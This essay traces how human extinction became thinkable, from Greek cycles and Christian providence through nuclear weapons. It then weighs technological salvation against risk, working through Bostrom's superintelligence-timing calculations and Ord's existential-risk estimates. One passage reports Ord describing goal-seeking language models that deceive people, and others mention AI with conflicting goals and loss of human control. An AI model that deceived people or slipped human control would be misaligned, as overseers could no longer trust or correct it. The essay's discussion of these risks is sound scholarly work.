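# Technological Salvation, Religious Eschatology and the Survival of Humanity

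## How the end of the world came to mean human extinction

People disagree about what, if anything, will save humanity from catastrophe. Some put their hope in technology, which they expect to end ageing, scarcity and disease and to help the species survive whatever might otherwise kill it. Others put their hope in God, and still others expect no rescue at all. Each expectation comes with an attitude to the dangers that could end human life. The disagreement depends on the idea that humanity could disappear for good, for no reason, while the rest of the universe carried on. This idea is newer than most people suppose.

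### The terms

Eschatology is a doctrine about the final events of history and the ultimate destiny of humanity. An apocalypse, in the religious sense, is an end of the present world that reveals its meaning, usually followed by judgement and renewal. Cytûn's *The End of the World?*, a lecture from the churches of Wales, gives a short example from the Second Letter of Peter. In that letter, a flood destroyed the old world in Noah's time, and God has decided to destroy the present heavens and earth by fire as part of his judgement on the godless.

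Human extinction is the permanent end of the human species. The term doesn't imply that this end has a purpose, is a judgment or leads to anything afterwards. In Salon (2023), Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of the subject, distinguishes at least six types of extinction and uses "terminal extinction" for the ordinary sense, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out forever, like the dodo. Permanence matters to the definition because several ancient writers believed that humans could die out and later return.

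Existential risk is a broader category than extinction risk. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term in 2002, defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction fits this definition, and so does a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A Nazi-style empire that collapsed after ten years would not, however horrible, because humanity could recover. Extinction is also not always an existential catastrophe. The universe will eventually run down, so humans will die out whatever they do and can only hope to avoid dying out early. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that an extinction as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision.

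In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan (2020) argues that apocalypse and extinction differ in kind, though both tend to involve fire and mass death. An apocalypse completes the meaning of history, by punishing the wicked or starting creation again, whereas extinction stops history partway through and teaches nobody anything. Moynihan finds no ancient myth in which the physical universe carries on regardless after the last human has gone, and none in which the end has no moral.

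Moynihan's underlying claim is that humans, though perhaps not the only valuable things, are the only beings known to evaluate, that is, to judge one state of affairs better than another and act on that judgment. If they died out, as far as anyone knows, no one would be left to find anything good or unjust. Extinction might not end value itself, since a dog's pain may well be bad whether or not anyone judges it so. But it would remove the only beings known to be capable of trying to put things right.

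*Human Extinction and the Pandemic Imaginary* gives a more practical reason for separating extinction from apocalypse. If extinction were just another apocalypse, scholars could assume that theologians and historians had already developed the tools to understand it, and could dismiss it as a biblical relic. But the book also warns against discarding every eschatological element of extinction when rejecting the comparison. Critics who see modern worry about extinction as secularized religion rely on those elements.

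### Why nothing could be lost for good

For most of Western history, the idea that humanity could end permanently conflicted with an older belief that nature never loses anything for good. Historians call this belief the principle of plenitude, according to which every real possibility is realised at some time. Since humans are evidently possible, the principle implies that if they vanished, they would exist again at some later time or in some other place.

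The Greek philosopher Xenophanes, born around 570 BC, knew of fossil sea creatures on Malta and Paros and inferred that the Earth alternates between dry ages, when life thrives, and wet ages, when water covers the land and kills everyone. According to Torres's *We're all gonna die!* (Salon, 2023), Xenophanes thought this cycle had already happened infinitely many times and would continue, with humans reappearing each time. Torres calls this temporary disappearance extinction in the weak sense, and finds the same idea in Empedocles and the Stoics. Aristotle similarly wrote that the arts and sciences had probably reached their height and perished repeatedly, so discovery mostly means recovering what people once knew.

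Later writers pictured this fullness as a great chain of being, a ranked series of creatures with no gaps. No species could die out, because its loss would leave a gap in a creation that God had made complete. Collapse of Industrial Civilization's *The Naked Apocalypse* (2025), a blog essay with little authority by itself, lists the chain and two Christian beliefs, the immortality of the soul and humanity's central place in God's plan, as the ideas that kept people from conceiving of extinction.

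The Greeks had accepted that humanity could vanish for a while. The Christian doctrine of providence ruled out even a temporary absence, because it held that God directs the world towards an end in which humans take part. Augustine, writing in Roman North Africa, compared the world to an oil press, in which famine and war squeeze people and separate good souls from bad. On Moynihan's reading, Augustine thought the pressure was real but never doubted the outcome.

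This confidence at first survived modern astronomy. Observers saw spots on the Sun and stars that flared and faded, and had to accept that suns die and might destroy populated planets. Many still believed that humanity was guaranteed to exist somewhere in the universe, even if the Earth burned. Bernard de Fontenelle, a French populariser of the new astronomy, wrote in 1686 that new stars replace the old ones and that no species can truly go extinct. Moynihan calls this attitude "cosmic nonchalance" and dates it from about 1600 to 1800.

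These pagan, Christian and scientific beliefs all implied that nobody could have a duty to protect the total amount of good in the universe, because it would stay the same whatever anyone did. People could still improve themselves, and Moynihan does not suggest that they were careless about their own lives. But it did not occur to them that a mistake could permanently reduce the amount of good in the universe.

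### What changed

Some of the concepts needed to think about extinction came from theologians. Around 1100 the Persian theologian al-Ghazali worked out ways to discuss what is possible based on logical coherence rather than observation. By about 1300 Christian philosophers were asking what other worlds God could have made, and William of Ockham was among those who considered a world with no human minds in it. They could describe such a world, though they were confident that God would never make it.

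Fossils undermined the idea of the chain of being. In the 1680s Robert Hooke and Edmond Halley suggested that ancient cataclysms had wiped out whole species, but few of their contemporaries agreed. From the 1740s on, the remains of enormous animals from Siberia and America puzzled naturalists. By 1800 the French anatomist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species, and he attributed such extinctions to a series of catastrophes in the Earth's past. If those species could disappear from the chain, humans had no special protection from extinction.

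The belief that humanity would return after a catastrophe persisted. In 1796 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace reasoned, as a modern risk analyst would, that a collision with a comet was improbable in any one period but that the chance accumulates over long stretches of time. He then assumed that civilisation would re-emerge afterwards. Baron d'Holbach had already abandoned that assumption in the 1770s, when he wrote that humans might be peculiar to the Earth and would vanish irreversibly with it. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a plague kills humanity and the rest of nature carries on. Moynihan considers the novel the first proper depiction of an existential catastrophe.

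The idea then met setbacks. In the 1830s scientists came to see the Earth and the heavens as stable systems, and theories of sudden catastrophe fell into disrepute for more than a century. After Darwin published *The Origin of Species* in 1859, many readers took evolution to mean improvement, and worried more that humans would degenerate than that they would die out. Los Angeles Review of Books' *Elites Against Extinction* criticizes Moynihan's book *X-Risk* for presenting the discovery of extinction as a triumph of Enlightenment reason without ever using the word "eugenics". The omission matters because eugenics was the political programme that grew out of the fear of degeneration. This criticism does not change the dates of the discovery, but it makes the history harder to read as moral progress.

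Historians also disagree about when people began to take extinction seriously. In FUTURES Podcast's *Humanity's Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, Moynihan says people began to worry about natural extinction around 1750 and about humans causing their own extinction around 1900. Torres starts in the 1850s, when physicists formulated the second law of thermodynamics and realised that the Sun would burn out and the universe decline into a lifeless equilibrium. Torres regards the earlier talk of comets and sunspots as speculation with little or no evidence behind it, and the second law as the first credible threat. Moynihan also lists this discovery but says it seemed too distant to be pressing. Their dates differ mostly because Moynihan looks for when people first described the possibility clearly, while Torres looks for when science gave them grounds to believe in it.

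They largely agree that nuclear weapons then moved extinction from speculation into government policy, though Torres thinks Hiroshima itself had little to do with it. For some years most people saw atomic bombs as more powerful versions of existing weapons, which could destroy a civilisation but would leave survivors. Hydrogen bombs were far more powerful. Torres calculates that if the largest one ever exploded were as tall as Everest, the Hiroshima bomb would be just under nine feet tall. In 1954 Castle Bravo, an American test in the Marshall Islands, produced two and a half times the expected yield and spread radioactive particles that scientists detected in North America, India, Europe and Australia. After one explosion had spread contamination that far, it was easy to imagine what a war could do. On 23 December that year, Bertrand Russell told a radio audience of about eight million that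 a war with many hydrogen bombs would bring "universal death".

Attention later returned to natural causes of extinction. In 1980 a team of scientists proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, and about ten years later the identification of a crater of the right age in Mexico persuaded most doubters. By the time Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in 2002, scientists could study both natural and human-made causes of extinction.

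### Did Christian belief have to decline first?

Torres argues that people stopped believing humanity was indestructible because of the loss of religious faith that spread through the educated classes in the nineteenth century. Until then, Torres writes in Salon, asking whether humanity could go extinct was like asking whether circles can have corners. On this account, fossils and bombs could frighten only people who had already given up the belief that humanity was indestructible.

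Two arguments support the comparison. According to the first, every human being is immortal, humanity is the sum of all human beings, and so humanity is immortal. This confuses souls with organisms. If every soul survives death, no person ever ceases to exist, but every human body on Earth could still die, which biologists would call extinction. The second argument is harder to refute. According to it, God's plan ends with a final judgement of good and evil, at which humans must be present. If they must be alive until then, no comet can kill everyone beforehand. Christians who believe that the dead rise to be judged could drop the requirement that humanity survive until the judgement, though few seem to have had a reason to do so before extinction became a credible threat.

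Several historical cases count against the strong form of the thesis. Ockham's world without minds shows that medieval Christians could conceive of what Torres says they could not, even if they were sure it would never happen. Kant, who thought that morality calls for faith in God, worried in the eighteenth century about a catastrophe that would push the human species aside, and wrote that without humans creation would be "a mere waste". In the 1890s the Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov, an Orthodox Christian, concluded that humanity could survive in the long run only by leaving the Earth. The thesis does fit d'Holbach and the Marquis de Sade, both notorious atheists. Moynihan credits Sade with the first proposal for voluntary human extinction.

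Torres's own dates raise a further difficulty. Torres says that secularisation reached the general public in the 1960s, but also that fear of thermonuclear extinction was everywhere soon after Castle Bravo in 1954. For several years, then, a public that was still religious feared human extinction. Torres even quotes John F. Kennedy, a Catholic, on the danger: he told the United Nations in 1961 that the planet might one day be uninhabitable. Torres could answer that unbelieving intellectuals had by then made the idea available and that believers picked it up from them. That is plausible, but saying that unbelievers had the idea first is a much weaker claim than saying that faith rules it out.

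Present-day believers also fit the weaker claim. *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, an essay for a Catholic publication, accepts the modern vocabulary of man-made existential risk and studies how the Church could help make humanity secure. On this view, faith may even help, because it can give people a sense of connection with their descendants and so a reason to make sacrifices.

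Torres has better evidence about what believers expect. Torres (2017) cites a survey by Bruce Tonn, published in 2009, in which Christians overwhelmingly did not believe that humans would become extinct. Tonn surveyed no Muslims, but Torres infers from Islamic teaching on the soul, heaven and hell that they would answer the same way. Somebody who answers "no" to that question has understood it, so the survey counts against the claim that extinction is unthinkable to Christians. It suggests instead that many of them feel assured that humanity will survive. Secular ideas have offered similar assurance, from Fontenelle's replacement planets to the Victorian faith in progress. The loss of Christian belief therefore removed one of several guarantees, though probably the most important one for many Europeans, and people could also keep their faith but come to doubt that it guaranteed humanity's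 survival against hydrogen bombs.

### Prevention, repair and compensation

Such people doubted some things and went on trusting others, depending on the kind of rescue they had in mind. "God will save us" can mean at least three things, and how a person should regard a catastrophe depends on which is meant.

God might prevent a catastrophe. Torres reports that Tim Walberg, a Republican congressman from Michigan and a former pastor, told constituents that God would "take care of it" if climate change was a real problem. God might instead let the catastrophe happen and repair the world afterwards, as in traditional Christian teaching about the end times, where a supernaturally restored world follows the cataclysm. Or God might compensate the victims after death, for example by giving everlasting life to the righteous who suffered on Earth.

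Suppose astronomers find a comet on course to kill everyone. A person who believes in prevention expects it to miss, and so gives the catastrophe a lower probability. A person who believes in repair can accept that it will hit, but expects people to live later in a renewed world. The damage would then not be permanent, so by Bostrom's definition the impact would not be an existential catastrophe. A person who believes only in compensation can accept both the impact and a permanently dead planet, and still believe that none of the victims is lost. Compensation changes how bad the deaths are for those who die, but it does not make human extinction on Earth less likely or less permanent.

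Christians who expect the world to be repaired disagree about the order of events. The Book of Revelation describes a thousand-year reign, which many readers take as a long age of peace. Premillennialists believe that Christ will return before it, and they usually expect the world to get worse until he does. Postmillennialists believe that he will return after it, and they usually expect the world to improve in the meantime. A premillennialist may therefore see a war as a sign that events are unfolding as expected, while a postmillennialist may see the same war as a setback.

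The distinction also applies to technological rescue. A spacecraft that pushed the comet aside would prevent the catastrophe, and a shelter with enough people and seed might let survivors repair some of the damage. Compensating the dead would be much harder, because engineers would first have to bring them back to life.

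## The view that technology will save humanity

Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian librarian who died in 1903, wanted people to use science to bring the dead back to life. Later believers in technological salvation have mostly had more modest goals, but they agree with him that people can solve humanity's oldest problems.

The best argument for this hope is that, unless a god intervenes, only technology could prevent death and extinction. If technology stands still, everyone now alive will die, nearly all of them within a century. The species will last longer, but sooner or later an asteroid or a supervolcano will threaten it, and within a few billion years the ageing Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable. Living modestly and peacefully would prevent none of this, so a society that gave up technical progress for the sake of safety would still die out eventually.

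Believers add that no known law of physics rules out ending ageing. Ageing involves a build-up of damage in cells and tissues, and the body already repairs some of it. People have also overcome evils that their ancestors took for granted. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, and global life expectancy at birth has reached about 73 years. This record doesn't show that people will overcome ageing too, but it makes it rash to assume that they never will.

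### From Fedorov to Kurzweil

According to the encyclopedia entry *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)*, Fedorov believed that people die because they neglect a God-given duty to regulate nature. He wanted them to redirect their energy from war to fighting floods, droughts and earthquakes, and eventually death itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)* describes his "common task" as the physical resurrection of all the dead through future science. The reunited families would then settle other planets.

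Fedorov did not think the living could become immortal and leave their ancestors in the ground. Chepurin and Dubilet (2023), in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, stress that he regarded resurrection as a debt the living owe to the dead. Dobieszewski explains that Fedorov preferred the Russian word for raising the dead to the similar word for resurrection because he meant something God accomplishes through human beings, not for them. In a letter reprinted in Fedorov's *What Was Man Created For?* (1990), a friend wrote that the plan was "not as crazy as it sounds", but immediately added that he had never shared Fedorov's view.

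J. D. Bernal, an Irish crystallographer and Marxist, left God out of his account of humanity's future. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, Bernal (1929) described people's struggles against the forces of nature, the weaknesses of the body, and their own fears and stupidities. He expected new materials and synthetic food to end want. Even then humanity would live on the surface of one planet, exposed to "the caprices of geological epochs", so he proposed that people build permanent homes in space. They would find far more energy there, because the Earth catches only about one two-billionth of what the Sun gives out. He also imagined engineers managing the stars as efficient heat engines, which would greatly prolong the life of the universe, though he allowed that the second law of thermodynamics might still bring it to an end.

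Bernal wanted to replace most of the human body with machinery, which would suit life in space better than flesh. This makes it hard to say whom he expected technology to save. In the last chapter he imagines scientists and like-minded people, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, developing into a new species. The rest might stay on Earth in what he calls a human zoo, managed so well that they never notice they are in one. He also considers that the new species might reduce the numbers of the old one in self-defence. In that case a species descended from humanity would survive, but most of the people whom the technology was supposed to save would not benefit.

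Julian Huxley, an English biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO, popularized the word "transhumanism" with a 1957 essay of that title. He wanted to overcome poverty, disease and the waste of human ability, mostly through the scientific study of what people can become and through better education and social conditions. He was also a prominent eugenicist. He wrote that the human species could transcend itself if it wished, but did not promise immortality or an escape from the death of the Sun.

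In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that computing power grows exponentially and that this growth speeds up every field that depends on information, including medicine. He predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that a "singularity", a profound transformation of human abilities, would follow in 2045. Microscopic robots would repair the body from inside, and people could eventually transfer their minds to more durable hardware. Intelligence would then spread through the universe and might influence how the universe ends.

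### Possible, likely or inevitable

Bernal, Huxley and Kurzweil would all call their hope naturalistic. They mean that the rescue would work through ordinary physical causes, that people would have to bring it about, and that nothing outside nature guarantees its success. It could therefore fail if, for example, a therapy does not work or 2045 passes without a singularity. Bernal began his book by warning that in scientific prediction our desires are "the most delusive guides", and ended it by complaining that even the least religious people still look forward to some superhuman event that will perfect or destroy the universe without their help. Fedorov fits the description only in part, because he expected people to do the work through science but also expected God to act.

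To claim that salvation is possible, someone needs to show only that no law of nature forbids it. This weak claim is reasonable for much slower ageing. Claiming that salvation is likely also requires evidence that people will find the methods and that nothing will destroy civilisation first. Bernal thought that his scheme, or something like it, had "about an even chance of occurring", but he gave no calculation, so the figure is best read as a statement of confidence. Huxley, with his condition "if it wishes", claimed little more than possibility.

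If salvation is inevitable, no war, accident or decision can prevent it. Kurzweil comes closest to this view when he argues that computing kept improving through wars and depressions. But people survived all those wars and depressions and could keep building computers. Past growth cannot rule out an event that would end it, and anyone who accepts that humanity could go extinct must also accept that its salvation is not inevitable.

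### The cost of delay

If technology is likely but not certain to save humanity, the timing matters. A century's delay would make no practical difference to surviving the death of the Sun, which is billions of years away, but it would matter for ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a technology would have saved them, each year of delay means tens of millions more deaths.

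In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that deaths from disease and aging are a reason to move quickly in building superintelligence, an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. He thinks it could cure all diseases and restore youth. It could also kill everyone. Critics have compared building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it to heart surgery on a patient who may die during the operation but will certainly die without it.

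The working paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom sets aside future generations, along with theology and other considerations he calls "arcane", and says a full judgement would have to include more. He assumes the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once.

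In a slightly simpler version of the calculation, someone with 40 years left would live another 1,000 if the technology succeeded and die immediately if it failed. If the probability of failure is *p*, the gamble gives (1 − *p*) × 1,000 expected years, and refusing it gives 40. These are equal when *p* is 0.96, so a person who wants only to maximise expected years should accept any risk below 96%. With Bostrom's 1,400 years, the limit rises to 97%.

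This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Another year's delay benefits a person as long as it raises the odds of a successful launch by more than it lowers their chance of living to see one. The table gives some of his results for people who value all future years equally. "Safety progress" is the share of the remaining risk that research removes each year.

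| Safety progress per year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | wait 8 months | wait 9.4 years | wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | wait 7 months | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 4.6 years |

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, launching now gives an even chance of a very long life. Waiting 9.4 years would reduce the risk at launch to about 19%. About one person in five would die of ordinary causes during the wait, but the overall chance of reaching the long life would still rise to roughly 64%. Waiting longer would add more ordinary deaths than it prevented at launch. When research makes little progress, waiting barely reduces the risk, so launching at once is the best choice in the model even at a 50% risk, as the top row shows.

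The later models add more realistic details. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a highly capable system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards that capability and pausing briefly before full deployment, often for months or a few years. He also warns that a badly run pause could backfire, for example by driving the work into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban. He denies that the analysis by itself supports any particular policy. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

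### Objections to the gamble

The 96% limit depends heavily on the assumption that success would give people 1,000 years of life. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, Bostrom's limit would fall to 33%. The hope of a very long life can justify a large risk only if such a life is fairly probable, and a technology that kills nobody might still not cure ageing. Suppose that a launch that kills nobody has a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,000 years and otherwise leaves them with their 40. The acceptable risk drops to about 71%, and with a one-in-a-hundred chance it drops to 19%.

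When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, readers pointed out that access also matters. One observed that average life expectancy would hardly change if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived to 1,400. Another argued that a partial failure could leave many people in permanent servitude, and that this would be worse than dying. Adding that possibility to the model would lower the limit further, though nobody knows by how much.

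People may also reasonably refuse to maximise expected years. As Bostrom notes, few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, although their expected years would be the same. Most people also value the next ten years more than ten years in the distant future. The limit in the simple case would fall from 96% to 80% if the value of a life grew only with the square root of its remaining length, and to 50% if years beyond the next 80 counted for nothing. Bostrom includes a milder aversion to risk in his later models and finds that it lengthens the best delay but leaves the general pattern intact.

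He resists the idea that a life is complete at about seventy and gains little from continuing. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to keep living, but it doesn't show how much anyone would value living past the age of 800.

The comparison with surgery fails on consent, because a heart patient decides for herself whether to risk her own life. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected on LessWrong that Bostrom's analysis treats the decision as a social planner's and leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that one can work out what would serve people's interests without settling who should decide. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it leaves open whether a company or a government may act on it.

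No single launch date would suit everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. By his formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, someone who expects to live five more years does best with an immediate launch, while someone who expects 75 more does best with a launch in about fifteen years. Launching early would force the younger person to take a risk for the older one's benefit, while waiting would let the older person die so that the launch is safer for the younger.

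The person-affecting view also leaves out everyone who would never be born if the attempt failed. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that humanity might well have died out as a result. Another reader noticed that the model assigns the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He also defended the person-affecting view as one part of a larger moral outlook.

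Even a small concern for future people justifies a much longer delay. The same reader reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years, and those who waited could still expect about 1,000 years of life. Using an earlier model, Binder similarly found in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more.

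Delaying superintelligence looks even better if people have another way to stay alive in the meantime. Bostrom considers a case in which it becomes certain that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then lead to no more deaths than a delay of less than ten years would now. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. This is a serious gap, because the urgency of his case depends on there being no other cure for ageing.

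Some readers proposed cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. A person who tries it takes a chance on a long life without risking anyone else's. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. Fedorov hoped that a later generation could raise everyone who had died. That would remove the urgency, because a delay would postpone people's lives without permanently ending any of them. The only irreparable mistake would be to leave nobody alive to raise the dead.

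## The view that technology both saves and endangers

Bostrom and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord think technology is also the most likely cause of that mistake. They share much of Bernal's and Kurzweil's hope, and think that only technology can protect humanity from some natural dangers and that it could lead to a far better future. But they also think it has created most of the existential risk humanity now faces. In *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, a 2019 talk, Ord said that humanity could survive for billions of years, but that it has gained the power to destroy itself before gaining the wisdom not to.

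### Ord's estimates of the danger

The claim that technology is the main danger rests on a comparison with nature. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics this century at 1 in 30, and the risk from natural ones at 1 in 10,000. Some evidence supports the low figure for nature. Humans have lived through at least 2,000 centuries, and if each had carried a 1% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. This record might be misleading, because only survivors can look back on one, but mammal species typically last about a million years, which also implies a risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. Engineered viruses and advanced AI have no such record, so Ord had to rely on judgement to estimate their risks.

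Ord's risk estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) covered the following hundred years. In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), he said which way each risk had moved but gave no new numbers.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's 2020 estimate | Change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | down |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | up |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | no clear direction |
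| AI with goals that conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 | no clear direction |
| All causes, including some not listed here | 1 in 6 | no new figure |

Ord lowered his estimate of the climate risk, partly because countries were emitting less than the worst scenarios assumed and partly because scientists had become more confident that the climate would not respond in the most extreme way. Nuclear risk had risen with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. The news on pandemics was mixed. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected to wait at least two. But governments then spent little on preparing for the next outbreak.

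In 2024, Ord took some comfort from the rise of language models, which learn from human writing and do not by nature pursue goals. But according to Metacast's *Toby Ord* (2025), a podcast summary, he now describes language models that seek goals and even deceive people, because developers further train them by rewarding success. The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, a podcast page that postdates the book, still puts his estimate of total existential risk at roughly one in six.

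Nobody should rely heavily on these numbers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord asking readers to treat his estimates as right only to an order of magnitude. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) points out that the usual way to test a forecaster is to set a deadline and wait, which doesn't work for forecasts of human extinction. He also reports a project in which AI systems forecast a less than 5% chance that AI will kill about a billion people by 2050. That figure and Ord's 1 in 10 can both be right only if most of the danger comes after 2050 or takes a form other than mass death, such as a permanent loss of human control.

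### Why standing still could be a catastrophe

Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes permanent stagnation, because it would drastically reduce humanity's potential even if everyone lived in comfort. By this definition, humanity would not become safe by giving up invention forever, even if technology causes most of the risk.

If people kept today's technology forever, natural dangers that hardly matter in one century would add up. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving the next million years. Existing weapons would make the odds worse.

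Suppose humanity was lucky, and ten billion people at a time lived on Earth until the Sun made it uninhabitable. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10¹³ stars and could support ten billion people around each. The society that stayed on Earth would have one ten-trillionth of that potential population. Measured by the number of good lives, stagnation would be almost as great a loss as extinction.

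"Catastrophe" here refers to how much good humanity would miss, so the word can apply even if nobody suffers. Many people will still find it absurd to apply it to a contented society, which is no disaster for the people who live in it. Someone who sees no loss when possible people never exist can reject the comparison with extinction, but would still have to count the existing people who died of diseases that further research could have cured.

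A halt in research would count as an existential catastrophe only if something prevented people from ever starting again, such as the loss of essential knowledge or resources, or a ban that nobody could ever repeal. Even a halt of three centuries would not count if people could then resume research.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* begins with what looks like an argument for developing technology faster. Stars are giving off energy that nobody uses. If our supercluster could support 10²³ people, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for each second we delay settling it. If computers could run human minds, Bostrom puts the loss at about 10²⁹ lives per second. On either figure, speeding up technology by one second would seem to do more good than almost any charity.

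He then argues that this conclusion is wrong because an existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of the future, whereas delay loses only a small part. Galaxies last for billions of years, but what people do now is unlikely to change the timing of space settlement by more than years or decades. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

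A short calculation reproduces the figure. Let *p* be the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe, *T* the length of the usable future and *d* the delay. If every year of that future is equally valuable, its expected value is *p* × (*T* − *d*). A delay that raises *p* by 0.01 breaks even when

(*p* + 0.01) × (*T* − *d*) = *p* × *T*, which gives *d* = 0.01 × *T* / (*p* + 0.01).

With a future of a billion years and a 99% chance of survival, *d* is ten million years. With a 50% chance, *d* is nearly twenty million years, because each extra percentage point is then a larger share of the total chance of survival.

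The ten-million-year figure illustrates a trade-off, not a proposed delay. If humanity waited that long with its present defences, natural disasters would almost certainly wipe it out first. The delays people discuss last months or decades, and would take away almost none of a billion-year future.

The reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers often use the paper's title to mean the loss of the whole future through extinction, but that Bostrom meant the loss caused by delay, which he thought people should usually accept for the sake of safety.

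### What the figure depends on

The calculation assumes that a good life adds value to the world even if the person would otherwise never have existed. Without that assumption, most of the loss disappears. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that, on this narrower view, sudden extinction would take some 40 years of life from each of about six billion people. He called this a large disaster, but roughly the same size as poverty and disease. Preventing it would be very important, but not more important than everything else.

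The argument also assumes that the delay will end. A pause that cut existential risk by one percentage point but had a 2% chance of becoming permanent stagnation would do more harm than good. A pause could also let a more careless developer take the lead, in which case the risk might not fall at all. The argument favours delay only when the delay makes humanity safer and people can end it.

The argument also depends on a long future. If humanity had only 10,000 years ahead of it, one percentage point of safety would be worth a delay of about a century, and with 1,000 years it would be worth about ten years. Discounting future goods has a similar effect. Bostrom thinks the loss from delay would still be enormous with some discounting, but if each year counted for 1% less than the one before, a percentage point of safety would be worth a delay of only about one year.

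High risk in later centuries would shorten the future too. If Ord's one-in-six risk applied to this century and every later one, humanity could expect to last only about 500 years, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would add about six years. To last a billion years on average, humanity would need to reduce the risk to around 1 in 10 million per century. Even the natural risk of 1 in 10,000 is a thousand times too high, so giving up every dangerous technology would not be enough without new defences against nature. Bostrom's figure of ten million years therefore makes sense only if humanity can become far safer than it has ever been.

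### Security, reflection and fulfilment

Ord calls that condition existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low because people have dealt with the immediate dangers and built institutions that stop new ones from getting out of control. He expects reaching it to take decades. People would first have to take the risks seriously, and then agree on international norms and treaties.

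In *The Precipice*, Ord adds two later stages. Once humanity is secure, he thinks it should work out what kind of future would be best, during a period he calls the long reflection. It would then fulfil its potential, which might include settling other worlds or changing human nature. Security comes first because an extinct species cannot correct its mistakes. Reflection comes before fulfilment because some choices, such as which beings to spread through the galaxy, may be impossible to undo.

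By Bostrom's arithmetic, a thousand years of reflection would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good outcome by only one in a million, because a thousand years is a millionth of a billion-year future. The harder problem is getting everyone to wait, since one impatient group with the means to settle other stars could make the choice for everybody else.

The evidence so far for the first stage is mixed. Before Covid, Ord had expected humanity to unite against a clear and present danger. It did for a few months, then split along the usual political lines. He was also surprised by how little people seemed to care that a laboratory accident may have caused the pandemic. But he noted that 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on AI safety in 2023. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he argued that a ban on superintelligence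 and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible. Existential security would need agreements like these to last far longer than any treaty has, and might also need intrusive enforcement.

### Acceleration, renunciation and choosing the order

People who accept that technology both protects and endangers can still disagree about what to do. Someone might favour acceleration because, if superintelligence could prevent pandemics and nuclear war, each year without it would prolong humanity's exposure to both. But Ord's estimates of the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, spread evenly over a century, come to only about 0.035 percentage points a year. A year's delay would therefore make humanity safer if it lowered the risk from AI from his estimate of 10% to below about 9.965%, which even slightly effective safety research would achieve.

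Many supporters of rapid AI development are instead concerned with national power. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump refused on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". This gives Americans a reason to want their country to develop advanced AI first, but it doesn't make the technology any safer.

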